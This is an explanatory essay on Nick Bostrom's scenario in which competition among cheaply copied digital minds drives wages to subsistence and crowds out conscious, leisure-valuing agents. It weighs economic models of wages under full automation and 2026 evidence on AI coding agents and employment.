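# Would AI that surpasses humans at every activity lead to a dystopia? Bostrom's scenario and the case that it can be avoided

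## What Bostrom warned of, and what he did not claim

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who spent many years at the University of Oxford, is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass human intelligence. Most of the book deals with a single AI that escapes human control and seizes power. In one chapter, Bostrom argues that even if nobody seizes power, the machines work, and the economy grows faster than it ever has, ordinary competition could gradually strip the world of everything that makes wealth worth having.

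Bostrom describes the extreme result of that process as a society more intricate and capable than any on Earth today, in which no being is conscious and there is nobody whose welfare matters. He compares it to a Disneyland with no children. People who work on AI safety have continued to cite the passage, and Raemon (2022), in *Takeoff & Takeover*, opened a collection of essays on the subject with it. Bostrom is troubled by the absence of conscious beings, not of humans. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had already explained that it seems to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon, as long as it is conscious and things can go well or badly for it. A planet of contented machines would therefore not be the outcome he fears. But most people value companies and states only for what they do for human beings, and a world that contained only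 such structures would be, in his phrase, "an uninhabited society", however rich it became.

The idea is much older than the present AI boom. Bostrom circulated a draft of the paper in May 2001 and published it in 2004, in a volume of essays on death. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), a short survey chapter, repeated the warning that minds able to copy themselves could quickly bring back mass poverty. *Superintelligence* then covered the subject in its eleventh chapter and added the economics of wages and capital. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asked instead what people would live for if AI went well and no practical task needed human effort. His working papers of 2025 and 2026 deal with nearer choices, such as who should own and finance advanced AI and when to build it.

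### The argument in five steps

A *multipolar scenario* is a future in which many powerful agents compete and none controls the world. A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. For Bostrom, that power could be a dictator, a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that most people share and that secures its own enforcement.

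An *upload*, or emulation, is a human mind run as software. To make one, technicians would freeze and slice a brain, scan the slices, map all the neurons and the strength of their connections, and run a model of that map on a powerful computer. A *digital mind* is any mind that runs as software, whether an upload or an AI. A *eudaemonic agent* is Bostrom's term for an agent that is conscious and spends some of its resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as friendship, music, or games.

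Bostrom does not list his steps in one place. Between them, the 2004 paper and the 2014 book give five.

1. Machines come to do every kind of work better than people do.
2. Human wages fall. Once a machine can replace a worker outright, no employer has reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs, and that may be less than a person needs to live on.
3. Digital minds multiply until their income is at subsistence. A digital mind can copy itself almost at once, and the copy is ready to work, so the population could double in days. No economy grows that fast. The result is a *Malthusian condition*, in which average income only just supports survival and reproduction.
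4. Competition favours minds without consciousness or leisure. If these cost resources and earn nothing back, agents that do without them take a growing share of the world.
5. No local power can opt out. A country that protected its eudaemonic agents at some cost in output would fall behind rivals that did not. In time the rivals would marginalise it or force it to drop the policy.

Each step depends on certain conditions. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of the start of the chapter, lists those behind the fall in wages: cheap substitutes for human labour, a rapid introduction, little regulation and strong protection of property. Under the same conditions the owners of capital become very rich, so a collapse in wages does not by itself make people poor. The slide to subsistence follows if new minds draw on a common pool of resources when they come into being, and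 parents could prevent it by endowing their offspring from their own wealth.

The loss of consciousness is the most speculative step. Bostrom presents it as a possibility nobody can rule out, and does not estimate its likelihood. It also depends on the step before it, because a mind can spend on a hobby and survive only while it has income to spare. At subsistence, it cannot compete with rivals that have no hobbies. Limits on copying would therefore give eudaemonic agents some protection, though perhaps not enough for Bostrom. He would still call it a disaster if their numbers held steady but their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing, because other agents would have used up resources that could have supported lives worth living.

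A society that tried to opt out of the race could come under pressure well before a rival reached its border. If its government expected to lose, it might cut back on eudaemonic activities in advance and so bring about the change it feared.

### A whimper rather than a bang

Bostrom borrows a line from T. S. Eliot to distinguish this process from the catastrophes most people picture. The world could end with a bang, through a designer pathogen, a nuclear arms race that leads to war, or a self-improving AI with badly chosen goals. Or it could end with a whimper, as the things people value gradually disappear while technology and organisation keep growing more complex. In the 2004 paper, Bostrom assumes that no bang occurs and considers what might still go wrong.

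Both count as existential disasters under the definition in Bostrom's 2009 chapter, which covers the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A whimper can meet that definition even if the population is in the trillions and output rises every year.

The distinction matters because the usual remedy for one danger does little for the other. Much work on AI safety tries to ensure that an AI system does what its makers intend, but in the slow process every system may already do that. The damage comes from the combined effect of owners' many requests for output, each of which looked sensible to the owner who made it.

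The two dangers also involve opposite distributions of power. An AI that took over the world would be a singleton, and its takeover would end the competition on which the slow process depends. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom notes that people might deliberately create a multipolar scenario for safety. That precaution against an AI takeover could then make the slow process possible.

### The Panglossian view and two objections to it

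Bostrom's 2004 paper argues against a kind of optimism he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. People who hold this view point out that simple replicators evolved into creatures with minds, language and reason, and that the last few hundred years brought longer lives, more productive labour and more knowledge. They conclude that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will probably keep leading to good outcomes.

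Bostrom replies that the record may owe a great deal to luck, and that an *observation selection effect* hides how much. This bias arises when only some outcomes leave anyone alive to observe them. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before producing a creature able to wonder about its origins. Every creature that did wonder would live on one of the other planets and would see only success in its planet's history. It would see the same history if success were close to certain everywhere.

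Observers are sure to find such a history behind them under either hypothesis. The ratio of the two likelihoods is therefore 1, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, leaves the odds unchanged. So the long success of life on Earth is no evidence that life's prospects are good in general. Bostrom allows that a much closer study of the details of evolutionary history might overcome this problem.

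The effect does not apply to the whole record, though. People could ask where they came from before modern medicine and industry existed, so their ability to ask did not depend on the gains of the last few centuries. Here Bostrom needs his other objection, on which he builds the paper. Even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, nothing guarantees that the good trend will continue. Consciousness and play arose under particular conditions of survival and reproduction. If technology changes those conditions, consciousness and play may turn out to have been "a transient phase in the history of intelligent life".

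### The hedges

Bostrom uses these objections only to support doubt. Early in the paper he says that it "will not claim that this is what will happen", and he recommends "a more agnostic stance". On whether the dystopian course is the default, the one events would take if nobody intervened, he writes that "we have no strong reason either for or against this assumption". He repeats the point in the conclusion: "We do not know that a dystopian scenario is the default evolutionary outcome."

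Bostrom's claim is conditional. If unchecked competition would lead to dystopia, then only deliberate control over evolution could prevent it in the long run, and only a singleton could exercise that control. He says that which policies make sense now is a separate question, because a singleton might reduce some risks and raise others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

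Bostrom thinks the bad future can be avoided, so showing that it can be avoided does not refute him. A critic would have to give a reason to expect that unguided competition would leave room for eudaemonic agents, or describe a remedy that works without a singleton.

Bostrom has since grown impatient with the idea that nothing much will change, but he still will not say which way things will go. In an interview with Coda Story, he likened the human condition to a ball rolling along a thin beam. He said it will probably fall off, and that it is hard to predict on which side. He also returned to the theme park, saying that it could be fully automated and run without staff, but would still need children to enjoy it.

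### How near AI is to the premise

In late 2026, machines do not do every kind of work better than people, but they have come much closer in some kinds. The most detailed measurements concern AI research itself. The main source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), a report on the company's own use of coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming and research tasks over many steps.

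EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by task, with rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. The rates also cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate.

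People seem to keep mainly the work that requires judgment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI still criticised the agents' research judgment. When asked about particular ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that humans are still central to AI development.

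Figures from the rival laboratory Anthropic support the same conclusion. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the estimate rests partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration.

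All this concerns work done at a computer, in companies that know the tools better than anyone, so it doesn't measure work such as nursing or plumbing. It is relevant to the later steps of the argument, because Bostrom applies his point about rapid copying to AIs as well as to uploads, and copying is already routine. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Whether such agents are minds in any morally relevant sense is a separate question.

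Capable machines are also not automatically cheap. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. Even so, in a survey of 101 people for the same report, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

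## What happens to wages when machines do every job more cheaply

A machine can raise a worker's pay by *complementing* the worker, which means making an hour of their time more valuable, as a plough does for the person who guides it. It can lower pay by *substituting* for the worker, which means doing the job instead. Bostrom accepts that machinery has so far complemented labour more than it has replaced it. Average wages around the world have risen for a long time, even though some workers, such as the English weavers who fought the mechanised loom, lost their livelihoods.

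Bostrom expects the trend to reverse because machines can complement workers at first and later replace them. His example in *Superintelligence*, reprinted in Afflictor's *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?*, is the horse. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of the surplus horses to meatpackers because there was no other work for them.

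Human wages would fall in the same way under the four conditions named earlier, and each condition removes a way to avoid the fall. Cheap substitutes for human labor cap pay at a low level. Introducing them rapidly leaves people no time to retrain or buy a stake in the machines. Light regulation means no law reserves jobs for people, and secure property keeps the machines' income with their owners, so people who own nothing have only their wage.

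### A worked example

Suppose an insurer gains $30 from each claim checked, a worker checks one claim an hour, and the worker needs $10 an hour for food, rent and other necessities. At first a machine would cost $60 a claim, so the insurer doesn't use it, and competition among employers can push the wage as high as $30 an hour. Then the machine's cost per claim halves every year.

| Year | Cost of one claim by machine | Highest hourly wage an employer will pay | Left after necessities |
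|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60.00 | $30.00 | $20.00 |
| 1 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| 3 | $7.50 | $7.50 | −$2.50 |
| 4 | $3.75 | $3.75 | −$6.25 |

The wage drops below the cost of living about seven months into the third year, even though a checked claim is still worth $30 to the insurer and the worker does the job as well as before.

In ordinary automation, the worker would leave around year 2 for a job that machines could not do. Under Bostrom's premise, changing jobs would not help, because the machine would be cheaper in the next job too. Falling prices might still save the worker. If machines also grew the food and built the houses, necessities might cost only $3 by year 4, and a wage of $3.75 would cover them. The outcome therefore depends on whether the cost of staying alive falls as fast as the cost of the machine. It may not, because food and housing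 take land and energy, which machines also need.

### The reply from comparative advantage

Economists often answer with *comparative advantage*, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* applies it to full automation: people will still be able to do as much as they can now, and unless robots are better than people by the same proportion at every task, there will be something worth trading. Italians, for example, earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would if they were the only people in it. In the simplest models, therefore, wages rise.

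Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, goes further. *Superintelligence 17* quotes his prediction that smart machines would always be complements, though the people they complement would change. He had just heard a doctor describe her work, and it sounded to him like the work of a therapist, friend and motivational coach. He thought people who are good at working with machines would become extremely rich and would employ others as something like personal servants, at decent pay. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he still expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and sees adjustment as the hard part.

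Ricardo's principle guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but how much the weaker party earns depends on how scarce the machines are. Suppose that in one hour a machine can either write software worth $1,000 or clean ten rooms, while a person can clean one room. Each room the machine cleans costs its owner $100 in lost software, so the owner would pay a person up to $100 an hour to clean, even though the person is ten times slower. Econlib uses this mechanism to argue that a shortage of computing power forces machines to specialise and leaves judgment, physical presence and improvisation to people. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* also uses comparative advantage to answer the fear, common among technologists, that people will become obsolete like horses.

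Now suppose that anyone can build and run another such machine for $5 an hour. Firms will add machines until an extra hour of software is worth only $5. A room cleaned by machine then costs 50 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that to clean one. The person still has a comparative advantage in cleaning, and both sides still gain from the trade, but the wage is 50 cents an hour.

A limit on the number of machines therefore protects wages, whether it comes from a law or from a shortage of chips or electricity. A shortage of land instead pushes wages down. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace a human worker in every task, as an enormous addition to the labour supply. In a textbook model, output is K^a × L^(1−a), where K is capital and L is labour, and the wage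 is (1−a) × (K/L)^a. If a is 0.4 and machine workers multiply L by a hundred while K stays the same, the wage falls to 16% of its old level. If K also grows a hundredfold, the wage does not change. But investors can't add land the way they add factories, so the wage keeps falling to the extent that production depends on land.

Trade also has drawbacks that the simple principle leaves out. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, said that if machines did nine tenths of a job to a very high standard, a person doing the last tenth might lower the speed or quality of the whole product. Patel added that future production lines may run on machine-to-machine communication at thousands of times human speed. A firm with such a production line could refuse human help even if it were free.

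### What the formal models find

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine would need for each. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits how much the others add to output.

Workers in this model earn more than an equal amount of capital as long as the ratio of capital to labour, K/L, is greater than Φ/(1−Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this premium disappears when Φ reaches 10/11, or about 91%. Only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks, but there are too many workers for those tasks, so some must compete with machines and earn only what a machine would for the same work. As Φ approaches this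 threshold, wages first rise and then fall. In one illustration, they rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, starting when machines can do about 83%.

Saving can delay the fall, because new capital makes labour scarce again. The path of wages depends on whether capital grows faster than automation spreads. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

- The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep pace for good.
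- Machines master every task within 20 years. Wages rise a little and then collapse before the process is complete, while growth settles at 18% a year.
- Machines master every task within five years. The collapse comes after about three.
- A burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once capital has caught up.

"Collapse" here means that the wage falls until it equals the return on a unit of capital. With the simulations' starting values, the wage formula gives an initial wage of about 1.4 units of output and a floor of 0.5, so workers lose nearly two thirds of their pay. The model doesn't include a cost of living, so it can't show whether a worker could survive on 0.5 units.

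When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as land or minerals to their model, with a tenth of all income going to its owners, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow case, and labour loses its premium by year 25. But when they let machines do research as well, productivity can rise so fast that wages grow again after a collapse. In their model, a government can also keep wages growing by holding automation back. This reduces output only slightly at first, but in time the economy forgoes almost all the output it could have had.

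Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from similar premises and concludes that wages level off. He assumes that machines can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy, logistics and science as likely examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is *supplementary*. Machines eventually enter all the bottleneck work, because human output in any part left to people would stay fixed while everything else expanded. A simple reading of Ricardo would suggest instead that machines specialise and leave part of the bottleneck work to people.

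From then on, a worker's wage is at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Measured in goods, that value does not fall towards zero, because all the essential tasks expand together and each new unit of computing power adds as much output as the last. But wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, or at most 10^28 for ten billion brains, and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54.

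Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If a small part of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. So if it is efficient for them to stay in the AGI economy instead, their work there must be worth at least that much. The argument covers total wages, so some workers could still lose. Restrepo concedes that it fails if production needs land or another finite resource, because the zone would have to compete with the machine economy for it.

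Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh's wage floor is likewise what people would earn if machines did nothing. They call the fall to that floor a collapse because they measure it from today's wages, which are higher because people work alongside capital. The two results are therefore more similar than they sound, and Restrepo's guarantee should be little comfort to someone whose pay now depends on good tools.

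Some work from 2026 looks more optimistic, but most of it concerns partial automation. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) point out that a smaller share of a larger output can be worth more. They prove that wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise pay. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. But once the share is below that level, further declines reduce wages, and full automation would push it far below. Similarly, in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the wage rises while AI complements labour and falls if AI is a perfect substitute.

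*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the last stretch before full automation, as the share of tasks that need a person shrinks towards zero. In the model, labour income survives if better tools and growth in the rest of the economy raise the value of the remaining human work faster than the amount of that work shrinks, and otherwise it vanishes.

In economic models, whether wages rise, level off or collapse depends mostly on what the model holds fixed. Wages can keep rising if people still do some tasks and capital grows fast enough, or if automated research keeps making everyone more productive. They level off if machines can do everything and only computing power is scarce. They are most likely to fall below subsistence when people and machines compete for the same land, minerals or energy. Bostrom's second step is sound under his conditions, provided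 that "cheap substitutes" means cheap compared with food and shelter.

### Work that buyers want people to do

Bostrom makes one large exception for work where customers may prefer humans, such as athletes, artists, lovers and leaders, just as some now pay extra for handmade goods. An audience might want to know that a musician is feeling the music, though Bostrom adds that engineers might build machines that feel it too. He reasons similarly about the horses that remain: a few do police work, but people keep most of them because they like riding and racing them.

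Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks this exception could be big. He places these jobs in what he calls the *relational sector*, meaning goods and services that buyers value more because a human took part. In the interview with Patel, he described a doctor's job in which machines do everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. The job survives if patients will pay more to keep a person in that role. His essay *What will be scarce?* (2026) opens with Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each store.

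Imas also ran an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a one-off print if a person had made it. When they were told that 500 copies existed, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made print did not change. Imas interprets this to mean that buyers already regard anything made by AI as a commodity, and that they pay for a connection with one artist. In a related experiment with Kristof Madarasz, according to another article in Fortune (2026), people were willing to pay about twice as much for an identical good when they learned that some others, picked at random, could not buy it. Follow-up work with Graelin Mandel found that AI involvement sharply reduced this premium.

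A larger test suggests the opposite. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a market for small computer games with 1,025 participants in the United States. Human designers improved a plain game through three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI working alone made other games from a single prompt, with no chance to test its design. Consumers said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play each new game for a minute instead of the original. They offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateur designers' games. The AI also beat 180 professionals from creative jobs, by a smaller margin, and consumers rated its games as more creative.

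Telling consumers who had designed a game made no clear difference. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents when they did not know and 6.0 cents when they did, and the change could easily be due to chance. The human designers had expected to win. Most had enjoyed the work, and about four in five were at least moderately proud of their game. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that GDP would not reflect the loss of such a job.

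The two sets of results are compatible if buyers care more about a relationship with the maker than about a label saying a human made the product. A one-of-a-kind print connects its owner with an artist in a way that a stranger's one-minute game does not connect with its player. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between makers and buyers might have changed their result, and that markets with star performers, such as music, may work differently. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) similarly distinguishes work that depends on a practitioner's presence and accountability from handmade goods such as ceramics, whose premium is the easiest for imitations to undercut unless buyers can check who made them.

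The sector may also stay small. Trammell asked Patel's listeners to imagine a Mongolian of the distant past who predicted that automation would give people their fill of horses, yurts and yogurt, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors kept finding new things to sell, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he thinks it could go either way. Imas agrees that a fast enough flow of new machine-made goods would drive labour's share to zero however much people enjoy human service, but he says the data needed to settle the question don't exist.

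Wages could be high even if labour earned only a tiny share of a huge economy, because the number of human workers is limited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human involvement as a future luxury, with labour surviving "not because it is efficient, but because it is scarce". Society could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. But they doubt that every such choice would last, since people might find it hard to defend a human judge who was plainly less fair than a machine. Restrepo raises a similar doubt about medicine, asking whether parents would refuse a sick child a far better machine doctor because it lacked a human touch.

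### Whether slow adoption gives people time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question whether machines will replace workers quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. Even if a laboratory invents a new method quickly, companies must turn it into products, and workers and organisations must change how they operate. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings around the production line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

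Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the tasks required for full automation keep changing. Once machines do a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do, some of which does not exist today. Machines might therefore learn every task that people do now without making human labour superfluous. Barnett's definition of AGI is meant to exclude this case, so it includes any new tasks that arise later.

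In Korinek and Suh's model, if some difficult tasks always remain unautomated, slower automation lets capital keep up, and wages can rise forever. If machines will one day do everything, slower automation only postpones the fall in wages. Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to settle which is true. They say they do not know what comes after the world they describe, and they consider prediction that far ahead futile. Their essay therefore weakens the case for a sudden collapse more than it answers Bostrom, who asks where unguided competition eventually leads.

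Automation can also hurt workers when it happens slowly. Imas told Patel that American telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to automate operators' work with technology that already existed. The displaced operators found other work, but at lower pay and often with too few hours. Imas thinks gradual job loss may be worse than a sudden shock in one respect, because governments respond to emergencies.

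### Wages and jobs in 2026

There is no clear sign yet that labour's share of income is falling towards zero, as Restrepo predicts it will. Wages have long made up about 60% of income. Some economists think the share has fallen over the past 20 to 30 years, but Imas told Patel in June that accounting methods changed during that time. He cited a paper by Atkinson that finds no fall when the methods are kept constant. Autor and Kausik show that pay need not fall even if labour's share does.

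If machines were replacing workers across the economy, employment should be falling. Imas said that the Budget Lab at Yale University had found almost no effect of AI on jobs, and that the share of Americans of prime working age with a job had been higher only at its peak in 2000. Even among software engineers, he saw at most a slight shortfall in junior hiring.

Call centres offer better evidence, because chatbots can already do much of the work. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by just under 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 by April 2026, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The decline began in 2024, as AI was spreading. Between 30% and 45% of call-centre staff leave each year, so employers can shrink the workforce without dismissing many people.

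By contrast, Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in May that overseas call-centre employment was still climbing. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that it nearly doubled in the Philippines between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. This growth does not rule out job losses from chatbots. Major American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home, so some of the work may have moved abroad. Most of the period from 2016 to 2025 also came before the chatbots. A lower price per call can also lead companies to offer more support, which would keep people employed for as long as some calls need a person.

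None of these figures shows whether Bostrom's forecast or a rival one is right. In a model where wages rise with automation before falling, wages and employment hold up until machines can do most tasks, so optimists and pessimists should both expect good numbers now. Similarly, the United States still had 26 million horses in 1915, before engines replaced most of them. The figures are, however, evidence against the claim that a general collapse in the demand for workers has already begun. The American call-centre data fit a slower displacement, in which employers leave some vacancies unfilled.

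Trammell suggests a more telling measure of automation, which counts the human work at every stage of a product's supply chain, including the making of the machines, rather than only at the final stage. By that measure, nothing is fully automated yet. In the American computer and electronics industry, capital and labour each receive about half of the income, and this split has been very stable. He expects labour's share to fall to zero for some goods, which has never happened before.

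## Why minds that can be copied could push incomes down to subsistence

Wages can stay above subsistence even if machines are cheap, as long as something limits the number of machines. The English economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834) studied the opposite case, in which the number of workers grows until food runs short. He argued that higher pay could not lift the working class out of poverty for good, because better-fed parents would have more surviving children, and the extra workers would drive wages back down.

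*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models the mechanism as Y = A × F(T, L), where output Y depends on technology A, land T and labour L. For most of history, technology barely improved and nobody could add land, but people could always have more children. Each extra worker had less land, so added less to the harvest. The population stopped growing when an extra worker produced only enough to keep one person alive.

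Suppose L people live on an island and share a yearly harvest of 100 × √L sacks of grain, and each of them needs two sacks a year. With 2,500 people, the harvest is 5,000 sacks and everyone has exactly two. Then a better plough doubles the yield. For a while each person has four sacks, so more children survive and the population grows. By the time it has quadrupled to 10,000, the harvest is 20,000 sacks and everyone is back to two.

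### Why the last two centuries were different

After the Industrial Revolution, technology improved faster than the population could grow, so labour became the scarce ingredient in production and wages rose. Some writers still expected Malthus to be proved right. Bostrom (2009) cites two of the best-known examples, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which forecast economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s.

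In the 2004 paper, Bostrom gives two reasons why people did not multiply as fast as their new wealth allowed. One is that human preferences are out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that people no longer want what would maximise their number of descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but very few men do. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which was enough until contraception let them have sex without having children. The other reason is that human reproduction is slow, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes about 15 years to mature.

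Bostrom doesn't expect the first brake to last. If technology and society stayed as they are, evolution would favour people who wanted children for their own sake or who disliked birth control. Culture could have the same effect faster. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and whose women had nine children on average. But that figure comes from a 1953 study, and Hutterite families have become smaller since, so a culture of large families can also fade.

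Many economists explain small families without appealing to evolution. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Malthus's model with the Barro-Becker model, which is usually used to study modern fertility. In the Barro-Becker model, higher wages make children easier to afford but also increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising them. If the second effect is stronger, richer parents have fewer children. The model also has no fixed resource such as land, so its population can grow without limit.

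### What changes when copying is instant

A digital mind needs no childhood, so nobody has to give up years of work to raise it. So on either explanation, much of what has kept human families small would not apply to digital minds.

Some digital minds might not want copies of themselves, but the population could grow even if none did, because firms would copy good workers as long as a copy earned more than it cost to run. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that this could push wages down towards the subsistence level of a machine, which may be too low to support a human or even an older, less efficient digital mind.

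The economy would have to grow extraordinarily fast to keep up with a population of minds that can be copied. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has estimated that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in fully industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, but a population that doubled every few days would still outgrow the economy.

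Space offers more resources, but the supply would grow too slowly to keep up with population growth. Suppose a civilisation spreads from Earth in every direction at the speed of light. After t years it has reached everything within t light years, a sphere with a volume of (4/3)πt³ cubic light years. If resources are spread evenly, the amount within this sphere grows with the cube of time. The table compares that amount with a population that doubles every year, with both set to 1 in year 100.

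| Year | Resources | Population | Resources per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1.33 | 1,024 | 0.0013 |
| 120 | 1.73 | about 1 million | 0.0000016 |
| 200 | 8 | about 10^30 | about 6 × 10^−30 |

Resources rise eightfold between year 100 and year 200, while the population rises by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that resources would increase "at a rate of ~ t²", meaning the amount gained each year. The civilisation acquires new territory only at the surface of the sphere, whose area is proportional to t², so its total territory is proportional to t³. In year 200 it gains territory four times as fast as in year 100 and holds eight times as much. The argument works with either power, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed power of t.

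Slower copying delays the fall in resources per mind. In year t, resources grow at a rate of 3/t, while a population that doubles every d years grows at a rate of 0.69/d. Resources per mind therefore rise until about year 4.3d and fall from then on. If the population doubled once a century, the peak would come around year 430.

The population in this example would not grow by a factor of 10^30, because every mind needs hardware to run on. Copying would use up the spare computers, and after that the population could grow only as fast as factories built more. But free copying would be so fast that it would absorb any new resources almost as soon as they appeared.

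### Who pays for a new mind

Rich countries support children whose parents cannot, and they can afford to because nobody can have a million children. Bostrom argues that guaranteeing an income to uploads would quickly bankrupt a government if they could copy themselves without limit. Suppose a government promises every digital mind $1,000 a year and has $1 trillion a year to spend. A million minds would cost $1 billion a year. If their number doubled every week, the annual bill would pass $1 trillion after ten weeks. Even if the government's budget doubled every two weeks, the bill would exceed it after about twenty weeks.

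The government could instead divide a fixed sum among everyone, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that equal payments would shrink until a human could not live on them. Payments based on how much good the money does would be no better for humans, because the sum that keeps a person alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

The result changes if whoever creates a mind must provide for it. Suppose a mind costs $1,000 a year to run and investments earn 5% a year after inflation, so an endowment of $20,000 can support one mind indefinitely. A mind with $1 million could make 49 copies, give each of them $20,000 and keep $20,000 for itself. None of the fifty could then make another copy without first saving another $20,000. The number of minds cannot exceed total wealth divided by $20,000, so once the population reaches that limit, it can grow no faster than wealth does.

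But all fifty now live at subsistence. The rule protects other families from the cost of this one's copying, but it doesn't stop a family from making itself poor. To keep incomes higher, the law would have to require a larger endowment. At $200,000 per mind, the same parent could make only four copies, and each of the five would have $10,000 a year.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes the same pattern among clans that start with some property and choose their own policies. Some spend everything and end up with nothing. Some multiply until their members are so poor that deaths almost match births. Others let their numbers grow more slowly than their capital, so their members become richer. If a government keeps moving wealth from these careful clans to the others, everyone approaches subsistence together. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that many people want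 to give capital to those who have none, but also dislike the idea of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which is where such giving leads if reproduction is unlimited.

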